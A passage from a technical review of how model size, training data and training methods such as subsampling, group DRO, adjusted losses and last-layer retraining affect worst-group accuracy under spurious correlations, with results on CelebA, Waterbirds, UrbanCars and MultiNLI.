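| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet, less clearly better on CelebA's worst group, and not detectably better on UrbanCars' worst group. Two models that differ by only 0.1 points on ImageNet have worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, where guessing would give 50%.

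The correlation between model size and UrbanCars performance is weak but may not be zero, and it depends somewhat on the wording of the descriptions. It rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 standard ImageNet templates, while the correlation on CelebA stayed almost the same.

Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars images by whether the background and a second object matched the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the second object did, and 0.16 when both did. They suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context agrees with the answer.

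### Matched comparisons of model size

Public models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation across 194 of them cannot isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 series in which only the size of the image encoder changes, while the model family, training data, resolution and patch size stay fixed. On average across 26 comparisons, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

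The CelebA change is negligible. The worst group is usually the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set, so each photograph accounts for 0.56 points. The UrbanCars change is larger but erratic, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. The table shows six of the 11 series, each from its smallest to its largest model.

| Family and training data | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (%) | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (%) |
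|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 83.3, 84.4, 78.9, 87.6 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 84.4, 79.2, 78.9 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224 pixels | 87.1, 84.1, 85.6 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B, 256 pixels | 86.7, 85.5, 85.9 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B, 384 pixels | 86.7, 85.5, 85.8 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, 378 pixels | 84.4, 86.0 | 76.8, 31.2 |

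The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs of sizes within the 11 series, so they are not independent, and a series with four sizes contributes six of them. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each series gives an average drop of about 11 points on UrbanCars. The drop is concentrated in SigLIP and SigLIP2, variants of CLIP with a different loss function, where the largest model was worse than the smallest in all five series. In the six CLIP and CLIPA series, the largest model was better in four, equal in one and much worse in one. The evidence that size harms the worst group therefore comes from certain families, and the SigLIP2 series share much of their design and training data.

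Swings of 40 points between neighbouring model sizes are also hard to explain by a gradual change in what the image encoder learns. A zero-shot classifier has no training step to set the boundary between two classes, so a model that gives slightly higher scores to the "country" descriptions for every picture will do badly on urban cars, whatever the background. Sarridis and colleagues did not separate this kind of error from reliance on the background.

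Accuracy can fall with model size because of the text encoder. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that zero-shot accuracy peaked and then fell as the text encoder grew, most clearly on fine-grained tasks. A linear classifier trained on the same models' image features showed no such decline. The models were trained on about 12 million image-text pairs, and the paper measures average rather than worst-group accuracy. Still, its results suggest that researchers should test the image features of the UrbanCars models directly before concluding that larger models rely more on context.

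### The size and quality of the training data

Data size predicted accuracy more consistently than model size did. Its correlation with accuracy on UrbanCars was between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four sets of images, including images in which both the background and the object conflicted with the car. The table gives average results for models trained on some of the datasets. A filtered dataset keeps only the pairs that pass a quality test.

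| Training data | Pairs | Filtered or curated | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 13 million | no | 3.8 | 44.4 | 21.2 |
| CommonPool | 128 million | no | 23.8 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| CommonPool | 1 billion | no | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | no | 74.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 |
| DataComp | 1 billion | yes | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
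| CommonCrawl | 2.5 billion | no | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| DFN | 2 billion | yes | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| DFNDR | 2 billion | yes | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Part of the correlation with data size probably comes from models trained on too little data to recognise much, such as those with an ImageNet accuracy of 3.8%. On UrbanCars, the CommonPool models stopped improving at a billion pairs.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR and CommonCrawl to curation alone. But the two datasets differ by only 0.3 points on CelebA, and DFN, which is also curated, is only nine points ahead of CommonCrawl on UrbanCars. Architecture may explain part of the gap, because DFNDR comes from the same project as MobileCLIP2, a family of small, efficient models with almost identical average results. The billion-pair CommonPool and DataComp sets differ mainly in filtering. Models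 trained on the filtered data are 28 points better on CelebA but no better on UrbanCars, the reverse of the pattern for DFNDR and CommonCrawl.

Better data seems to help some worst groups a great deal, but which groups benefit depends on the filter and the task. Sarridis and colleagues also compared seven sets of models that differ only in their training data, and larger and curated datasets tended to give better worst-group results too. Even among models trained on curated data, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 0.10.

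Other measures of bias also seem to depend more on the data than on model size. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) tested how strongly CLIP models associate social groups with pleasant or unpleasant ideas. It considered model size, architecture, and dataset choice and size as possible causes, and found that the pretraining data predicts the bias.

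More data of the same kind may not be enough to reduce disparity, however. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, making nine models in all. Zero-shot error on ImageNet fell from 41.2% for the smallest model with the least data to 24.9% for the largest with the most. Representation bias, the paper's measure of disparity, was between 33 and 38 in all nine models and was lowest in the smallest model with the least data.

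## Training methods that change how size affects the worst group

In the 2020 experiments, larger models did worse on the smallest groups because reweighting loses its effect once a model fits all its training data. Several other training methods still work at that point or keep the model from reaching it. They differ in how many group labels they need and how much they lower average accuracy, and researchers have tested only some of them on models of different sizes.

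### Discarding examples until the groups are equal

Subsampling removes random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size as the smallest, then trains on the remaining examples with ERM. Sagawa and colleagues tried it in the same 2020 paper. On CelebA it leaves 1,387 images per group, in total 3.4% of the training set. On Waterbirds it leaves 56 per group, in total less than 5%.

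A wide network trained on subsampled CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The effect of size also reversed, with larger models trained on subsampled data having lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data.

The number of examples that a model has to memorise explains the reversal. On the full simulated data, a classifier that relies on the spurious features has to memorise 300 examples, and one that relies on the core features has to memorise about 476. Subsampling leaves 150 examples in each of the four groups. The first classifier still has to memorise 300, which is now half of the data, but the second has to memorise only about 95, so the solution with the smallest weights relies on the core features.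 Reweighting does not change the number of examples that either classifier has to memorise.

Subsampling requires group labels for the training set, and it raises average error. The best ERM models on CelebA had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the subsampled network. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using a large model and using all the data. Both reduce average error, but in their experiments a low worst-group error required giving up one of them.

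### Why fewer examples can give a better boundary

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) analyses the max-margin classifier, which logistic regression tends towards. Its boundary lies midway between the two classes' closest points, so it depends on the most extreme examples, and those usually lie further out in a larger class. Standard learning theory considers the worst classifier that fits the training set perfectly. It suggests that discarding data should do harm, because more classifiers fit a smaller training set perfectly and the worst of them can only get worse.

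Suppose that a majority class follows a normal distribution around −4 and a minority class one around 4, both with variance 1. On average, the largest of 10,000 majority examples is about −0.15 and the smallest of 100 minority examples is about 1.49. The boundary midway between them is at about 0.67, where the minority's error is about 4 in 10,000. That is about 14 times as high as with a boundary at 0, which would give both classes an error of about 3 in 100,000. The boundary lies at 0 on average if 9,900 majority examples are discarded. The errors are tiny in both cases because the theory assumes that a boundary can separate the training classes.

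The benefit of discarding data depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread evenly over a fixed interval, its examples reach almost to the edge of that interval whether there are 100 or 10,000 of them. The boundary stays near the middle, so discarding data does not help.

When the classes are balanced but the groups are not, the imbalance tilts the decision boundary. A small group's examples can lie entirely inside the region covered by the larger group of the same class, so they do not affect the max-margin classifier. The classifier is then the one that the majority groups alone would produce, which uses the spurious feature. This happens only if the majority's most extreme examples reach further than the minority's by more than twice the distance that the spurious attribute moves an input. With groups of 10,000 and 100, the attribute could move an input by at most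 about 0.67 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only fairly weak spurious features.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested balancing on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset. They trained a new last layer on a balanced subsample, using either all 2,048 of the network's features or only the four directions in which the features varied most.

| Dataset | Features | ERM, average accuracy | ERM, worst group | Balanced, average accuracy | Balanced, worst group |
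|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 89% | 63% | 93% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 88% | 66% | 94% | 89% |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 95% | 36% | 91% | 83% |
| CelebA | 4 | 95% | 40% | 90% | 83% |

A model can memorise few individual examples with only four features, so balance can help without a very large last layer. Average accuracy rose on Waterbirds, probably because the rare combinations are much more common in its test set than in its training set.

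### Group DRO needs a network that does not interpolate

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues train with group DRO by giving each group g a share q_g of the total weight. When the algorithm draws an example from group g with loss ℓ, it multiplies q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales the shares to add up to one. It then takes an ordinary training step scaled by q_g. Groups with high losses gain weight, and training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

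Once a network interpolates, the shares stop changing and the training steps become tiny, even if the network misclassifies most new examples from a small group. Regularisation prevents this. The table shows the effect of weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and of stopping after a few epochs. The figures are test accuracies for a ResNet50 on the image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI.

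| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
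| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. A strongly regularised network cannot fit every training example, and ERM fits the small groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

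Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2 on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

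Reweighting can also work if the network does not interpolate. The researchers compared ERM, reweighting and group DRO, tuning the weight decay and stopping time of each. Reweighting, which drew examples from every group equally often, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points below ERM's on Waterbirds, 2.0 points on CelebA and 1.4 points on MultiNLI.

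This approach needs group labels for the training examples and for the validation examples used to tune the regularisation. The experiments used only one network size per dataset, so they show that a large network can do well on its worst group, but not whether a still larger one would do better.

### Losses whose adjustments survive interpolation

Changing the loss function can make group weights matter even in a model that interpolates. The vector-scaling loss, from *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, is

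$$\ell=\omega_g\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)+\iota_g}\right)$$

where f(x) is the model's score, y is 1 or −1, and ω_g, ι_g and Δ_g are constants chosen for each group g. The first, ω_g, is an ordinary weight. When the margins are large, adding ι_g inside the exponential is the same as multiplying the loss by e^(ι_g), so its effect also fades. For unequal classes, *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that training with additive adjustments is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a change in the constants added to each class's score.

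The multiplier Δ_g has a lasting effect because it scales the margin. On separable data, training tends towards the smallest weights that satisfy Δ_g·y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every example, so a group with a small Δ_g gets a large margin. In the earlier case with a majority example at −1 and a minority example at 1, multiplying the minority's loss by 9 had no lasting effect. With Δ = 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the boundary settles at −0.8, because the minority example needs nine times the majority's margin.

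*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) proves that requiring a larger margin for minority examples can also stop a linear classifier from using a spurious feature. When there are far more features than examples, every training example ends up with exactly its required margin. Since the examples are then nearly perpendicular, the classifier is roughly a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and its required margin. With 2,700 majority examples at a margin of 1 and 300 minority examples at a margin of 9, both groups contribute equally to the sum. The spurious parts cancel because they point in opposite directions in the two groups, while the core parts add up.

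Behnia and colleagues set each Δ_g roughly in proportion to the size of its group. If the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, their bound on worst-group error goes to zero as the number of features grows, however imbalanced the groups are. With equal Δ_g, no choice of weights or additive terms achieves this when the imbalance and the spurious signal are strong. Simulations with a growing number of features were consistent with these results. However, the total signal in these models grows with the number of features, so a larger model also has more information than a smaller one.

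The result is compatible with the impossibility proof of Wald and colleagues, which assumes a minimum margin relative to the length of the weights. Giving a tiny minority very large margins lengthens the weights, which makes the majority's margins small relative to that length.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) keep ordinary weights but change the shape of the loss. The usual classification losses shrink exponentially as the margin z grows. Their loss behaves like the logistic loss for small margins and like 1/z^α for margins of at least 1. Once every margin is at least 1, doubling them all divides every example's loss by 2^α, so the relative effect of the weights never fades. In the two-example case, with α = 1 and a weight of 9, the boundary settles at −0.5, which gives the minority example three times the margin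 of the majority one.

The best weight for the smaller class can be much larger than the ratio of the class sizes. For two classes with far more features than examples, Wang and colleagues find that a class τ times smaller needs a weight w of about τ³, or 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance. The weight must be this large because an example's margin z is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, w/z², so z grows only as the cube root of w. With this weight, the test error goes to zero in a setting where the max-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8.

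They also trained ResNet-50s on 2% of CelebA, which included only 33 blond men, without regularisation and past the point of perfect training accuracy. Weights had little effect with the usual loss but improved accuracy with the new one, and squaring the weights improved it further. With group DRO added to each, the new loss gave worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than the vector-scaling loss.

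Both losses need careful tuning. On a cats-and-dogs task, the vector-scaling loss reached 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published range and ten percentage points more after a wider search. Wang and colleagues also found that simply undersampling the larger groups was a strong competitor.

Both methods need group labels for the whole training set when the adjustments differ by group. The CelebA experiment used a test set with groups of equal size, so it does not show how much the new loss lowers average accuracy on the natural mix of photographs. It also used only one network size, so the evidence that these losses make extra size beneficial comes from linear theory and simulations.

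### Correcting a model after ordinary training

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, left the original training unchanged. They found that a network trained with ERM often separates the groups reasonably well in its internal features, but that its scores are shifted by a consistent amount for some groups. This suggests much of the error comes from the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction.

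Their first correction changes the cutoff. A binary classifier normally predicts "blond" when its score is above zero. Suppose that blond men have scores around −1 and other men around −5. A cutoff of zero misses most of the blond men, but a cutoff of −3 for men separates the two groups without retraining. The user chooses the cutoffs on validation data with group labels, and must also know the attribute of each new example, which here is whether the person in the photograph is a man. Finding this out may be impossible or inappropriate.

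The second correction freezes the network and retrains its last layer, for example on data with equally sized groups. It can be used without knowing which group a new example belongs to. According to Menon and colleagues, both corrections were competitive with methods that change how the network is trained. With such corrections, larger models could have lower error both on average and in the worst group.

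*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* made the approach widely known as deep feature reweighting. The method trains the new last layer on a group-balanced subsample of held-out data, so only the held-out examples need group labels. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a balanced last layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 36% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91%. The most direct evidence across models comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who had earlier compared 78 networks per dataset and found that worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy once the last layer had been replaced.

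These results suggest that large networks trained with ERM often learn the core features but use them poorly. This may not hold for every task. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

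### Retraining on imbalanced data

Earlier studies found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. In December 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested possible reasons for this on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, with a ResNet-50 or a BERT model.

Experiments did not support one explanation for why a last layer retrained on held-out images could find a better boundary. Under this hypothesis, ordinary training gives all the training images of a class the same features, determined by the majority group, while the features of held-out images still vary. The training features did not collapse in this way, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The retrained layer was also still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of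 steps, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

A controlled experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that retraining helps because its data are better balanced. The researchers kept the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A retrained network had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained from the start on data with the same balance as the retraining data.

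This also explains why some methods seemed to work without group labels. On Waterbirds, earlier work took its held-out data from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Another method weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples that the network gets wrong come disproportionately from small groups, so this weighting indirectly balances the groups.

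Retraining the last layer can also make up for a poor choice of balancing method. On CelebA, upweighting the smaller class throughout training gave low worst-group accuracy, but retraining the last layer on class-balanced data, which required only class labels, raised it to the level of the best class-balanced network. The loss weights used in retraining still need the kind of adjustment that Stromberg and colleagues derived, because the held-out set often has about as many examples as the last layer has features.

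The December 2025 study used one network size for each dataset, so it measured the effect of retraining at that size but not how the benefit changes with width.

### When the balance of groups matters

Equal groups are not the only training mix that works. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a linear classifier for many different mixes of four groups. In their model, the core and spurious features are normally distributed around values set by the label and the attribute. If the two labels are equally common and the spurious feature is equally informative for both, the accuracy on each group is

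$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\rho\,m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\rho^2m_2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the core and spurious features separate their two values, and ρ is the classifier's weight on the spurious feature relative to the core one. The sign is plus for groups in which the attribute matches the label and minus for the others.

With m₁ = m₂ = 2, balanced training data give ρ = 0 and an accuracy of 92.1% in every group. The researchers calculated the accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, for 117,649 training mixes. A tenth of them, including some that are far from balanced, came within about 0.3 points of the balanced result. If 90% of both waterbirds and landbirds were on land, for example, two groups would each make up only 5% of the data. But the background would not help predict the type of bird, so the best classifier would still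 ignore it. A correlation between attribute and label therefore matters more than unequal group sizes, at least when there are enough examples of each group.

An equally weighted average can still hide a weak group. At ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 93.9% for the matching groups and 89.7% for the others. The average of 91.8% is only 0.3 points below the balanced result, but the worst group is 2.4 points below it. The theory also assumes that training finds the best classifier for the given mix, so it leaves out noise from small groups and the effects of model size.

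In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on a fixed number of examples, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. In skin images collected from different sources, accuracy on one source was almost ten points lower when the fine-tuning data contained none of its images.

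The distance between groups in the pretrained network's features predicted these differences better than a group's share of the pretraining data or the original network's accuracy on the group. Neither of those was a consistent predictor. If the feature distributions of two groups within a class differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event), then any last layer's accuracies on the two groups differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.02, the gap is at most two percentage points, whatever the mix of groups in training.

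The distance between groups can indicate, before anyone collects more data, whether a different mix of groups is likely to help. Rebalancing for the last layer is unnecessary when the distance is small. It may not help even when the distance is large, because the last layer may already ignore the direction in which the groups differ.
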